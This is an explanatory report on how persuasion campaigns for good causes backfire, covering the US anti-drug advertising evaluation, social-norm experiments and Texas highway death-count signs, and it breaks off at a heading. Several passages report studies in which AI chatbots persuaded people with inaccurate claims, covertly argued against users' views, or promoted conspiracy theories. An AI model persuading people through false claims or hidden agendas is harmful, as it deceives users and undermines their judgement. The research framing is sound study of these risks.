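# Backfire risks when AI systems are deployed to persuade people toward good causes

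## What it means for a persuasion campaign to backfire

Prosocial persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do for a purpose the persuader considers good for them or for society. Health departments, road safety agencies and charities have long done this through posters, television adverts and doorstep appeals. In recent years, researchers and some organisations have begun using chatbots to urge people to vaccinate, give to charity, sign petitions and abandon conspiracy theories. These chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and write replies to whatever a person types. The deployer is the organisation that puts a persuading chatbot in front of the public and sets its goal.

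Persuasion with a good purpose can fail, and it can also do harm. Some medicine leaflets carry a pictogram of a pregnant woman in a red circle with a slash across it. In an example from the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, cited in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, some readers understood that pregnant women should avoid the drug, while others thought the drug was a contraceptive. A patient who overlooks the pictogram is no worse off than she would be without it, but one who relies on the drug to prevent pregnancy is worse off and may end up taking it while pregnant, which the pictogram was meant to prevent.

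A campaign backfires when it moves the outcome it targets in the opposite direction from what its makers intended, compared with what would have happened without the campaign. A null result is a finding of no detectable effect in either direction. A side effect is harm to something the campaign did not target, such as trust, other causes or people's judgement. A campaign can reach its target and still have side effects.

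Each of these terms depends on a comparison. Suppose vaccination in a town rises from 40% to 45% during a campaign, but would have risen to 50% without it. The campaign has lowered vaccination by 5 percentage points, even though the rate rose. Nobody can observe the same town both with and without the campaign, so researchers randomly assign people to receive the message or to join a control group, which receives nothing or the existing alternative, such as a standard leaflet. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike in other respects.

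Even a randomised trial can leave room for doubt. *Changes in adolescents' and parents' intakes of sugar-sweetened beverages, fruit and vegetables* reports a trial of a school health programme in which mothers' soft drink intake had moved in the wrong direction after 20 months.

The researchers offered four explanations, of which only the first two would make the result a real backfire. The mothers may have resented the pressure. The programme may have raised the amount of drinking they found acceptable, by describing common habits in order to argue against them. The mothers may have become more aware of what they drank and so reported it more accurately than the control group did. Or the result may be due to chance.

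### Routes to harm

In 2007 the communication researchers Hyunyi Cho and Charles Salmon published a typology of the unintended effects of health campaigns. Kraak and Consavage Stanley (2021) list its eleven types in *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns to Develop a Typology*. Obfuscation is confusion about a risk or how to prevent it, as with the pregnancy pictogram. Boomerang is the typology's word for backfire, and researchers disagree about how often factual corrections boomerang. Culpability arises when a message seems to blame individuals for problems their circumstances cause, and it can lead to a boomerang. According to *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities*, obesity messages that people perceived as stigmatising made them eat more and lowered their motivation to lose weight.

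Other types concern who gains and who loses. Social reproduction means that a campaign reinforces the differences already present in its audience. Gans (2019), in *Promoting Public Health Disparities*, compared a health appeal with a non-persuasive control message and found that the appeal widened the gap between the people least engaged in healthy behaviour and everyone else. Opportunity cost means that one cause is neglected because another has taken the attention or the money, as when a donor gives to the charity a chatbot recommends and has less left for others. System activation means that a campaign causes reactions outside its intended audience. If a health department's chatbot gives bad advice and newspapers report it, people who never used the chatbot may trust the department less. Enabling means that a campaign increases the power or improves the image of particular institutions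 or industries.

The remaining four are dissonance (distress at the gap between the advice and one's own experience), apprehension (needless worry), desensitisation (people stop responding after many repetitions) and social norming. In this typology, social norming means pushing the groups most at risk to the margins of society, not making a behaviour look common.

Making an unwanted behaviour look common is an important way that campaigns backfire. It works through the descriptive norm, which is what people believe most others do. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe, 2016) mentions drug prevention programmes that left young people feeling that everyone else was trying drugs, and drinking questionnaires that prompted some light drinkers to catch up with their peers. *Differential effects of exposure to social norms campaigns* (2006) examined 393 students at two universities who read messages about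 how much other students drink. Most moved their estimates of this drinking towards the figure in the message. Their attitudes changed only slightly, and not always in the desired direction. Students whose attitudes became less healthy drank more than those whose attitudes improved. An average over all the students could hide this harm, which falls on the people the campaign most needs to help.

Phone-based health programmes are more similar to today's chatbots. Cao, Cao and Sutherland (2025), in *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, reviewed 15 studies and identified 26 distinct unintended effects, 22 of them negative. Daily reminders, for instance, could undermine people's own motivation, or lower their confidence by reminding them of their failure at a hard task. The review included only studies that mentioned unintended effects, so it cannot show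 how often they occur.

Reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom to decide feels under pressure, helps explain several of these results. An order or a warning implies that somebody else has made the choice. People can reassert their freedom by disputing the message, turning against its sender or wanting the forbidden thing more. The soft drink researchers cite an experiment by Bushman in which warnings about fatty products made people want them more. In *Avoiding the Boomerang*, by Fishbein and colleagues (2002), viewers rated 16 anti-drug adverts as significantly more effective than a control programme and six as significantly less effective. The ratings did not measure drug use, but the researchers advised showing the bad consequences of drugs instead of telling adolescents to "just say no".

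A chatbot may meet less resistance than a person would. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a human, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. A discussion of exercise times poses little threat to anyone's freedom, so the finding may not carry over to vaccines or drugs. If it does, people may be easier to persuade but could also miss more bad arguments, because arguing back is one of the ways they catch them.

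### Persuasion and manipulation

A campaign can move people in the intended direction and still wrong them by the means it uses. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to worsen a person's decisions or reduce their control over them. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

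Persuasion can cause harm through its process or its outcome. Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. Rational persuasion is usually permissible as a process, but it can still lead to harm when the people involved lack a relevant fact. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone persuades another person, on good grounds, to feed a child a nutritious meal, but neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

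They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. AI persuasion adds another difficulty. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it moved people, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A conversation full of figures looks like rational persuasion, but if some of the figures are false, it is partly misrepresentation, and the person in the chat can seldom tell.

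### The standard experiment and its limits

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from variants of one design. In Hackenburg and colleagues' version, participants first rate their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants randomly assigned to the persuasion group then talk with an AI that argues for the statement, typically for about 14 minutes and six exchanges. Those in the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then rates the statement again.

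The effect is the average final rating in the persuasion group minus the average final rating in the control group, adjusted for people's initial ratings. Averages of 62 and 50 give an effect of 12 points, while averages of 47 and 50 mean the conversation backfired by 3 points. The control group has a neutral chat because spending 15 minutes with a chatbot, or answering the same question twice, might shift answers by itself.

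When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. For the human persuaders, whom the AI had outperformed, the later estimate was 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −1.1 to 1.9. This null result does not show that the effect was zero, because a small benefit and a small backfire both fit the data.

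Ratings of this kind are attitude outcomes, which record what people say they think or intend, whereas behavioural outcomes record what they do, such as signing or paying. Success on one does not guarantee success on the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which used real petitions and a neutral-chat control, found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

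The design's main limitation is that researchers pay participants for their attention. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether, or in what contexts, unpaid people would talk to a bot that is trying to persuade them. This matters for backfire because people who would resent an uninvited bot have little reason to join such a study, so the experiments may leave out the people most prone to reactance.

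By late 2026 this limit was central to a dispute over why so little AI persuasion had been observed outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that laboratory results do not transfer because real audiences do not volunteer their attention. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also regards attention as the bottleneck, but cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

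Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that real-world effects look small and gives that impression more weight than the experiments. But Linch thinks experiments might understate what AI can do, because published studies lag behind the newest models and researchers are kept from drawing out a model's full ability by practical constraints and by ethical ones that a malicious persuader would ignore.

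The election evidence has no control group, so nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts, and it concerns AI-generated adverts rather than conversations. A field experiment by Kalla and colleagues (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, deserves more weight. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

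The 21 points also show how much can happen once a person takes part, so the setting matters a great deal for anyone deploying AI for a good cause. A stranger can ignore an unexpected text, but someone who opens a clinic's website with a question about a vaccine is already giving it the attention that the sceptics consider scarce.

### How a chatbot differs from an advert

Unlike an advert, which is fixed before anyone sees it, a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just typed. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that the same back-and-forth lets a manipulative system adjust its tactics in real time. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) list personal tailoring and two-way conversation among the features that make these systems effective. Tailoring by demographic profile may matter less than people have feared. Simon describes a study of more than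 42,000 people in the UK in which personalising answers added little, while answers with more facts were more persuasive.

A chatbot also talks in private, so a misleading chat has only one reader who might complain, while a misleading billboard has thousands. Deployers cannot have staff read every conversation, and El-Sayed and colleagues give this lack of human review as a reason for precaution. They also worry that a chatbot could persuade someone over a long acquaintance in steps too small to notice. The eight-week experiment tested something close to this and found very little effect, at least on one economic policy.

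An AI system's errors can also spread further than a canvasser's. A canvasser who misremembers a vaccine's side effects misleads the households on a few streets, and other canvassers will make different mistakes. When one model serves the whole campaign, its error can reach everyone who asks the same question. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The deployer's choice of model therefore sets the error rate for its entire audience.

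Finally, a chatbot can change after the trial. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. The models could raise belief substantially, but one, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused the task, and an instruction to provide only accurate information greatly weakened the effect. A trial result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested. If the supplier updates the model or the deployer rewrites the instructions, the public may be talking to an untested chatbot.

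## The US anti-drug advertising campaign for teenagers

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign was a US government programme that relied mainly on paid advertising. Congress authorised it, and the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy ran it from 1998. It aimed to teach people aged 9 to 18 to reject illegal drugs, to stop them from starting (particularly on marijuana and inhalants) and to persuade occasional users to quit. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) puts the government's spending between 1998 and 2004 at nearly $1 billion. Appropriations for those years were higher, at $1.225 billion, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

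The drug policy office consulted more than 200 experts and piloted the adverts in 12 metropolitan areas before running them nationwide. Its planners assumed that the media reinforce attitudes more easily than they change them, so they concentrated on young adolescents who did not yet use drugs. The adverts were meant to keep these adolescents disapproving of drugs as they grew older, and the office expected drug use to fall within two to three years.

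### What the adverts said

Advertising agencies made most of the adverts for free. Whenever the campaign bought a slot, the broadcaster or publisher had to donate public service space of equal value. By the campaign's own figures, it bought enough advertising between September 1999 and June 2004 to reach the average young person 2.5 times a week.

Some adverts taught ways of refusing drugs. Others promoted alternatives to drugs, such as soccer, with the slogan "My Anti-Drug". More than half of the youth advertising on television and radio dealt with the harm drugs do, such as damage to health and schoolwork, and for a time with the connection between drugs and terrorism.

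In October 2002, partly because early evaluation results suggested no benefit and perhaps some harm, the office launched the Marijuana Initiative. For more than a year, almost all its youth advertising on television and radio warned about the consequences of marijuana. The office also raised its main target age group from 11–14 to 14–16 and began testing every television advert before it aired. From February 2004 it added adverts that urged parents and friends to step in when a teenager was using drugs or alcohol.

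### How the evaluators measured the effect

The campaign covered the whole country, so the evaluators had no unexposed teenagers to serve as a control group. They compared teenagers who had seen many of the adverts with those who had seen few. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues published the core results in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (2008). Orwin, Cadell and colleagues had earlier given the government a fuller account of the same survey in *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (2006).

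Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of homes in four rounds, ending in June 2004. They spoke to 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the last. The response rate was 65% in the first round, and between 86% and 93% of those still eligible took part in each later round. For privacy, respondents heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen.

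The evaluators measured exposure in two ways. For general exposure, they asked how often a teenager had recently seen or heard anti-drug adverts of any kind. For specific exposure, they played adverts that the campaign had broadcast in the previous two months and asked how often the teenager remembered seeing or hearing each one. They also played some adverts that had never aired. About 11% of respondents claimed to have seen these, compared with 45% for those that had aired.

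If teenagers who remember many adverts use more marijuana, the adverts may have drawn them to the drug, or an interest in the drug may have made them notice the adverts. A single interview cannot separate the two explanations. The evaluators therefore took teenagers who had never used marijuana, recorded their exposure to the adverts at one round of interviews, and asked at the next, a year or more later, what they thought about marijuana and whether they had used it. Any marijuana use reported at the second round began after the first, so it could not have affected which adverts they had remembered then.

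Some other factor may still explain both. For example, a teenager who spends many unsupervised hours watching television may see more adverts and also have more chances to smoke. The evaluators used propensity scores to address this. They estimated how likely each teenager was to recall many adverts, based on a long list of characteristics that included school performance, family life, media habits, friends' marijuana use and appetite for risk. They then compared teenagers with similar likelihoods who recalled different amounts, and adjusted for their answers in the earlier round. This method can balance only the characteristics that the survey measured.

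### Mostly nothing, and some harm

Most of the analyses showed no effect. Among 12½- to 18-year-olds, 7.8% had used marijuana in the past month in 2000 and 8.2% in the first half of 2004, a difference well within the margin of error. Poor reach cannot explain the lack of effect, because by 2004, 74% of this age group recalled seeing specific campaign adverts on television at least once a week, and they generally liked them. Yet exposure had no detectable delayed effect on attitudes to marijuana or on confidence in refusing it. About a quarter of existing users quit within a year, and those who had seen more adverts were no more likely to quit.

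Parents who saw more of the adverts talked with their children about drugs more often, but the evaluators found little sign that this changed what the children believed or did.

Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the campaign had no benefit partly because American teenagers already heard a lot against drugs from schools, parents and the news, and its ads added roughly one minute a week to that.

All the significant delayed effects that the evaluators found were the opposite of what the campaign intended. They expressed the size of each effect with a statistic called gamma. Among all pairs of teenagers who differ both in how much advertising they recalled and in whether they later started using marijuana, gamma is the share in which the more exposed teenager started, minus the share in which the less exposed one did. A gamma of 0.10 means that the more exposed teenager started in 55% of these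 pairs and the less exposed one in 45%. A gamma of zero means no relationship.

The table gives some of Orwin and colleagues' results for teenagers who had not used marijuana at the earlier interview, averaged over all the rounds. The least exposed teenagers recalled fewer than four adverts a month on the general measure, or fewer than one on the specific measure. The most exposed recalled 12 or more.

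| Answer at the next interview | Exposure measure | Least exposed | Most exposed | Gamma (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will definitely not use marijuana in the next year | General | 82.3% | 78.4% | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Will definitely not use marijuana in the next year | Specific | 83.0% | 80.1% | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.01) |
| Thinks few other young people use it regularly | General | 55.1% | 52.9% | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.02) |
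| Thinks few other young people use it regularly | Specific | 62.7% | 53.5% | −0.08 (−0.12 to −0.04) |
| Has started using marijuana | General | 10.7% | 12.5% | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Has started using marijuana | Specific | 10.4% | 12.1% | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |

More exposure also predicted a weaker sense among teenagers that their parents and friends expected them to stay off marijuana (gamma −0.05, interval −0.08 to −0.02).

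Over the whole period, exposure had no significant effect on whether teenagers started using marijuana, but the results from the last rounds look worse. Hornik and colleagues found that greater exposure at round 3 predicted starting by round 4, with a gamma of 0.11 (interval 0.00 to 0.22). Among teenagers interviewed about their exposure in the first half of 2003, at the height of the Marijuana Initiative, gamma was 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34). According to GAO, the unfavourable effects on starting were strongest among 12½- to 13-year-olds, girls, African Americans and teenagers at lower risk of drug use.

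The evaluators ran many tests, so some will be significant by chance. Orwin and colleagues' table of delayed effects contains 48 results for separate periods, of which seven are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce two or three, with about half favouring the campaign, but all seven are unfavourable. This pattern is some evidence of harm, though the seven results are not independent because the tests draw on the same teenagers and on related questions. Orwin and colleagues were also worried about the 2003 result, because unusually few of the least exposed teenagers had started using marijuana, which made everyone else look worse by comparison. Nobody could explain why so few had started.

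There is fairly strong evidence that the campaign did not reduce marijuana use, and moderate evidence that it made marijuana seem more common and more acceptable. The evidence that it led more teenagers to try the drug is weak because it comes from one period and a few subgroups.

### Did the warnings make marijuana look common?

Orwin and colleagues suspected that the adverts had changed the descriptive norm. Few of the adverts told teenagers how many of their peers used marijuana. But a teenager who sees warnings several times a week may reasonably conclude that the government would not run so many unless many people her age used the drug. Using it then seems more normal, and she becomes more likely to try it.

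Many teenagers already overestimated how common marijuana use was. In 2000, about 6% of 12½- to 18-year-olds used it regularly, which the survey defined as ten or more times a year, but only 58% of non-users thought that few of their peers did so. The campaign's plan had proposed telling teenagers that most young people do not use drugs, which would have been true and useful. Orwin and colleagues found that very few adverts up to mid-2003 included this message.

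To test their suspicion, they also examined teenagers' beliefs about how many of their peers used marijuana. Teenagers who recalled more of the adverts did think the drug was more common, both at the same interview and at the next. Among non-users who thought at least some of their peers used marijuana regularly, 21% had started a year later, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did.

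The gap between 21% and 9% does not show that the belief caused the behaviour. A teenager who says her friends smoke marijuana may be right, and those friends can offer her some. GAO reports that non-users who had been offered marijuana were three to seven times as likely to have started using it by a later interview as those who had not.

The kind of harm fits the explanation rather well. Exposure to the adverts changed teenagers' beliefs about other people but not their own attitudes to marijuana, and they rated the adverts favourably. If reactance had been the main problem, one would expect them to dislike the adverts or to see marijuana more positively.

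The timing fits this hypothesis less well. Orwin and colleagues proposed that the Marijuana Initiative did the most damage because its harder-hitting warnings strengthened the implied message. But warnings about harm made up less than a third of the youth advertising on television and radio during the first round of interviews, and about 60% during the second. Of the two, only exposure in the first round was followed by a significant rise in the belief that marijuana was common. If the warnings had caused the rise, one would expect the reverse. Orwin and colleagues say that adverts about refusing drugs might carry the same implication, since they too assume that drugs are a problem. The difference between rounds may also be noise. GAO said it could not draw a conclusion about the hypothesis.

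### The electricity experiment

An experiment on household electricity gives much clearer evidence that a descriptive norm can backfire. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) told households their neighbourhood's average energy use. High users cut their consumption, but low users increased theirs.

Suppose the average family uses 20 units a day. Telling families this accurate figure encourages one that uses 28 to cut back, because it learns that it uses more than its neighbours. It also has the unwanted effect of encouraging a family that uses 12 to use more, because it learns that it could use a good deal more and still be ordinary.

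The researchers also tried a version that added a smiling face to the figure for households that used less than the average and a frowning face for those that used more. The team's retrospective, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2018), reports that the smiling face eliminated the increase among low users. Psychologists call such a signal an injunctive norm because it concerns what other people approve of rather than what they do. According to Stanford SPARQ's *Emoticons Reduce Energy Use*, the smiling face shows thrifty households that they are doing well and should carry on, and the method works best where people care about their neighbours' opinions.

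A teenager who has never tried marijuana is like the family that uses 12 units. She already uses none, so learning that others use the drug can only move her towards using it. The electricity experiment makes this account of the campaign more plausible but does not prove it, because the households received an explicit number about a respectable activity, while the teenagers would have had to infer the norm from adverts about an illegal one.

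It is also unclear whether adding a smiling face would have made the campaign work. The anti-drug adverts were full of disapproval, so teenagers almost certainly knew the official view. However, disapproving of drugs is different from expressing approval of the large majority who were not using them, which is closer to what worked for electricity.

### The objections and the auditors' judgement

The drug policy office rejected the evaluation in an August 2006 letter, which GAO (2006) printed as an appendix. It mainly objected that nobody could establish cause and effect without either a control group or measurements from before the campaign. The office wrote that major advertisers rarely try to prove cause and effect, and rely instead on testing adverts in advance and tracking them afterwards.

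GAO replied that the office had promised in 2001 that this evaluation would show how far changes in drug use were due to the campaign. It also noted that an expert panel had called the work "pretty impressive" in 2002, given the constraints. These points show that the office was inconsistent, but they don't answer its complaint, because without random assignment, some unmeasured difference between more and less exposed teenagers could explain the results.

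GAO had a better answer to the concern about the missing early measurements. If the evaluators missed a benefit because they started late, the benefit would have had to appear within months and then last for years. National surveys showed no sudden change at that time, and the office had not expected one.

Another weakness is that the study relied on teenagers' memory of the adverts. A teenager who was curious about marijuana might remember more of them, and the test with fake adverts could not detect this because her memories would be accurate. Adjusting for earlier intentions removes part of the problem. GAO also points out that recall closely followed the amount of airtime the campaign bought, so it reflected real exposure to a considerable degree.

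Studies of this kind do not link every campaign to worse outcomes. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed young Americans over time and also relied on their recall of the campaigns. Those who remembered the national "truth" campaign against smoking were less likely to start. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke", which the tobacco industry sponsored, became more inclined to smoke soon but were not significantly more likely to start.

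The evaluators also relied on teenagers' own reports of drug use. If adverts make people more reluctant to admit to using marijuana, the most exposed teenagers will under-report it the most. This bias would make the campaign look more effective than it was, so it cannot explain the unfavourable results.

The office suggested that the survey itself might have caused those results, because up to four long interviews about marijuana could have stirred the teenagers' interest. Psychologists have found that asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to engage in it, and the letter cites a 2006 study that found this for illegal drugs. GAO answered that the office should have stopped the survey if it believed this, and that it had not raised the idea in earlier meetings. The interviews alone also cannot explain why teenagers who had seen more adverts did worse, because those who had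 seen few were interviewed too.

The office also pointed to falling drug use. One national survey recorded a 19% decline in teenagers' current use of illegal drugs over four years, but that decline had begun before the main phase of the campaign. GAO observed that teenage pregnancy and juvenile violence had also been falling, which suggests that broader changes contributed.

The strongest evidence in the office's favour came from smaller studies. In 45 South Dakota high schools, Longshore and colleagues found less marijuana use among pupils who saw the adverts weekly and took an enhanced drug prevention course, though the adverts had no effect on their own. In Lexington and Knoxville, Palmgreen and colleagues found that the first six months of the Marijuana Initiative reduced use among teenagers who seek out intense and risky experiences, but not among other teenagers. A later study by Alvaro,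 summarised in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, followed 2,993 adolescents for a year. Those who thought well of the campaign's adverts later used less cannabis, but only if they had already been using it.

Palmgreen's and Alvaro's results are compatible with those of the national evaluation. They suggest that the adverts may have suited teenagers already drawn to drugs, while the national evaluation found the most harm among younger and lower-risk teenagers, whom the campaign originally aimed to protect.

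GAO concluded that the evaluation was credible. It acknowledged that the survey had found 30% fewer eligible households than expected, but judged that the households it reached resembled the population. GAO was most confident about the lack of benefit, both over the whole period and after the 2002 changes. It described the unfavourable effects on starting marijuana use as small and limited to certain periods and groups. It advised Congress to consider limiting the campaign's funding until the office could show that the advertising worked.

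### Smaller budgets and "Above the Influence"

The budget had already shrunk from $195 million in 1998 to $100 million in 2006. It was $99 million in 2007 and fell to $60 million in 2008, according to Hornik and Jacobsohn. The auditors' advice may have contributed to the 2008 cut, but it was not the only cause, since the budget was already falling.

By then the office had changed the adverts. In November 2005, it launched a new brand, "Above the Influence", which encouraged teenagers to fulfil their potential by resisting negative influences, including peer pressure to use drugs. The theme is a plausible improvement, because it presents refusal as independence. The office reported that within six months more teenagers recognised the brand than had recognised the previous one, and that the campaign had won several industry awards. GAO was unimpressed by the awards, because teenagers had also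 recognised and liked the earlier adverts.

The best prior evidence for the new approach was a study by Slater and colleagues of a local campaign with a similar strategy. In the eight communities that ran the campaign, young people took up marijuana and alcohol at no more than half the rate of those in eight communities that did not. But local leaders chose and adapted their own materials, so the result may not apply to a single national campaign.

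*Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) examined the national version. It compared 210 media markets between 2006 and 2008, using records of how much advertising each market received rather than teenagers' memories of it. Among eighth-grade girls (about 13 or 14 years old), the odds of past-month marijuana use were about a third lower with greater exposure. This is encouraging, particularly because the earlier campaign had looked harmful for girls, among others. But it is an association in one group, and markets that received more advertising may have differed in other ways.

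Advertising about risk evidently helps in some cases. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young Americans and linked a later national anti-smoking campaign to lower odds of starting to smoke. Nobody has shown exactly which features distinguish the campaigns that worked from the one that did not.

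### What carries over to a chatbot

If a school's homework chatbot brings up marijuana with a 13-year-old who had not been thinking about it, she may wonder why and conclude that people her age must be using the drug. The campaign's results give some reason for concern, since the signs of harm were clearest among the youngest and lowest-risk teenagers. A deployer could have the chatbot wait until the user raises the subject.

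If marijuana use does come up, a chatbot may help by accurately saying how few teenagers use it. In 2004, for example, about 92% of American teenagers aged 12½ to 18 had not used marijuana in the past month. This works only when the unwanted behaviour is rare. In a town where most parents skip a vaccine, the true figure would make skipping it look normal. A chatbot there should still answer honestly when somebody asks, but it doesn't need to open with the number.

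A chatbot can also find out a person's views or habits before choosing what to say. In the electricity example, it could give the neighbourhood average to the family that uses 28 units and only congratulate the family that uses 12. But asking also raises the subject. If the drug policy office was right about its interviews, a chatbot that asks every teenager about drugs could create some of the interest it is meant to prevent.

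Other features of the campaign apply less to chatbots. Its adverts ran for years on television, radio and in cinemas, and that scale may have contributed to the implied message that drug use is common, because teenagers could see that the whole country was receiving the same warning. A single private conversation suggests much less about what other people do. A user who asks about marijuana already has the drug in mind, so the chatbot is not introducing it. If she says that everyone at her school smokes, the chatbot can also correct her.

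The effects of a chatbot are also easier to measure. The campaign's evaluators had no control group and had to rely on teenagers' memories of the adverts they had seen, whereas a chatbot's deployer has a record of every conversation and can randomly assign who is offered one. But the usual experiment asks about the topic itself a few minutes after the chat, so it would probably have missed the campaign's harm. The teenagers liked the adverts and their attitudes to marijuana held steady, but the harm appeared a year or more later in their beliefs about other people.

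## Death counts on Texas highway signs

A road safety message in Texas appears to have caused crashes within minutes of drivers passing it, whereas the anti-drug campaign may have done harm slowly, by changing what teenagers believed about one another.

In August 2012, the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) began using the state's hundreds of electronic highway signs, which normally show travel times and warnings of trouble ahead, to display the number of people killed on Texas roads so far that year. The messages took forms such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". In its announcement, TxDOT (2012) said the count would remind drivers that driving deserves their full attention. Its director expected a "direct impact on driving behavior".

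The signs were already in place, so showing death counts cost very little, and other states adopted the practice. *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers*, an article from the University of Toronto's transport research institute, reports that at least 28 states have shown the counts to about 90 million drivers since 2012. In Illinois, the transport department, the state police and the public health department all supported the idea. Drivers also believed that death statistics made safety messages more effective. But Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen, who later studied the Texas signs, write in *The Dark Side of Nudges* that they could find no earlier attempt to measure whether the counts worked.

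### One week a month

The effect of the death counts is hard to measure because operators tend to show them when a sign has nothing more urgent to display, which is when the road is quiet. A simple comparison of hours with and without the message would therefore find fewer crashes when it was showing, even if it had no effect.

Texas highway signs showed the death count for only one week each month, the week before the state's transport commission met. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020), published in revised form in *Science* in 2022, used this schedule to compare each stretch of road with itself. For example, it compared crashes just past a sign between 2 and 3 pm on Thursday 18 July 2013, during a week when the count was shown, with crashes on the same stretch at the same hour on the other Thursdays that month. The study covered 886 signs and all reported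 crashes from 2010 to 2017, and adjusted for rain and public holidays.

The study compared weeks when the death count was scheduled to appear with weeks when it was not, regardless of what each sign actually showed. Operators could replace the count with a crash warning, so the hours in which it appeared were safer than average. The schedule followed the commission's calendar, which did not depend on traffic.

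Hall and Madsen checked whether the week before a meeting was more dangerous anyway. They looked at the same weeks before August 2012, when the signs did not yet show death counts, and found no difference in crashes near the signs. They also looked at the road leading up to each sign, where drivers had not yet read it, and found no rise. The second check is weaker because it works only for signs with no other sign in the 10 km before them. Only a quarter of the signs qualified, mostly in rural areas or at the edges of cities.

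### How many more crashes

In campaign weeks, crashes over the 10 km after a sign rose by 1.36%. In a simpler comparison that used only the years with messages, crashes rose by 1.8% over the first kilometre and 0.8% between 7 and 10 km. The increase faded faster where no other sign followed, so later signs probably renewed the effect. Newser's *Highway Safety Warnings Appear to Backfire* (2022) reports a larger rise near the sign from the revised version, 2.7% over the first 0.6 miles.

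The 1.36% figure understates the message's effect while it is displayed. An average sign showed the death count for 19 minutes an hour in campaign weeks and about one minute an hour in other weeks, a difference of 30 percentage points in display time. Dividing 1.36% by 0.30 gives a rise of about 4.5% when a sign shows the count continuously. Hall and Madsen give a range of 4.5% to 7.9%, which they compare to the effect of raising the speed limit by 3 to 9 miles per hour. The upper figure treats the Sunday before each campaign as part of it, because operators often started early. The lower figure is safer because, as they acknowledge, adding that Sunday changes the result more than they would expect from their display records.

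The researchers calculate that the messages caused about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas, at a cost to society of around $380 million. Only 0.58% of crashes are fatal, too few to detect an effect, so they extrapolated the deaths by assuming that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes.

The figure of 2,600 is also less certain than the finding that crashes rose. Over the eight years, about 850,000 separate crashes happened within 10 km of a sign. If they were spread evenly over the calendar, about 24,000 a year fell in campaign weeks, and a rise of 1.36% would account for only about 330 of them. To reach 2,600, the effect would have to be much larger or extend well beyond the signs. Hall and Madsen found 1.98% more crashes across the whole state in campaign weeks, but that estimate depends almost entirely on how unusually safe the week before the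 meeting was in the years before the messages began.

### Why a death count might cause crashes

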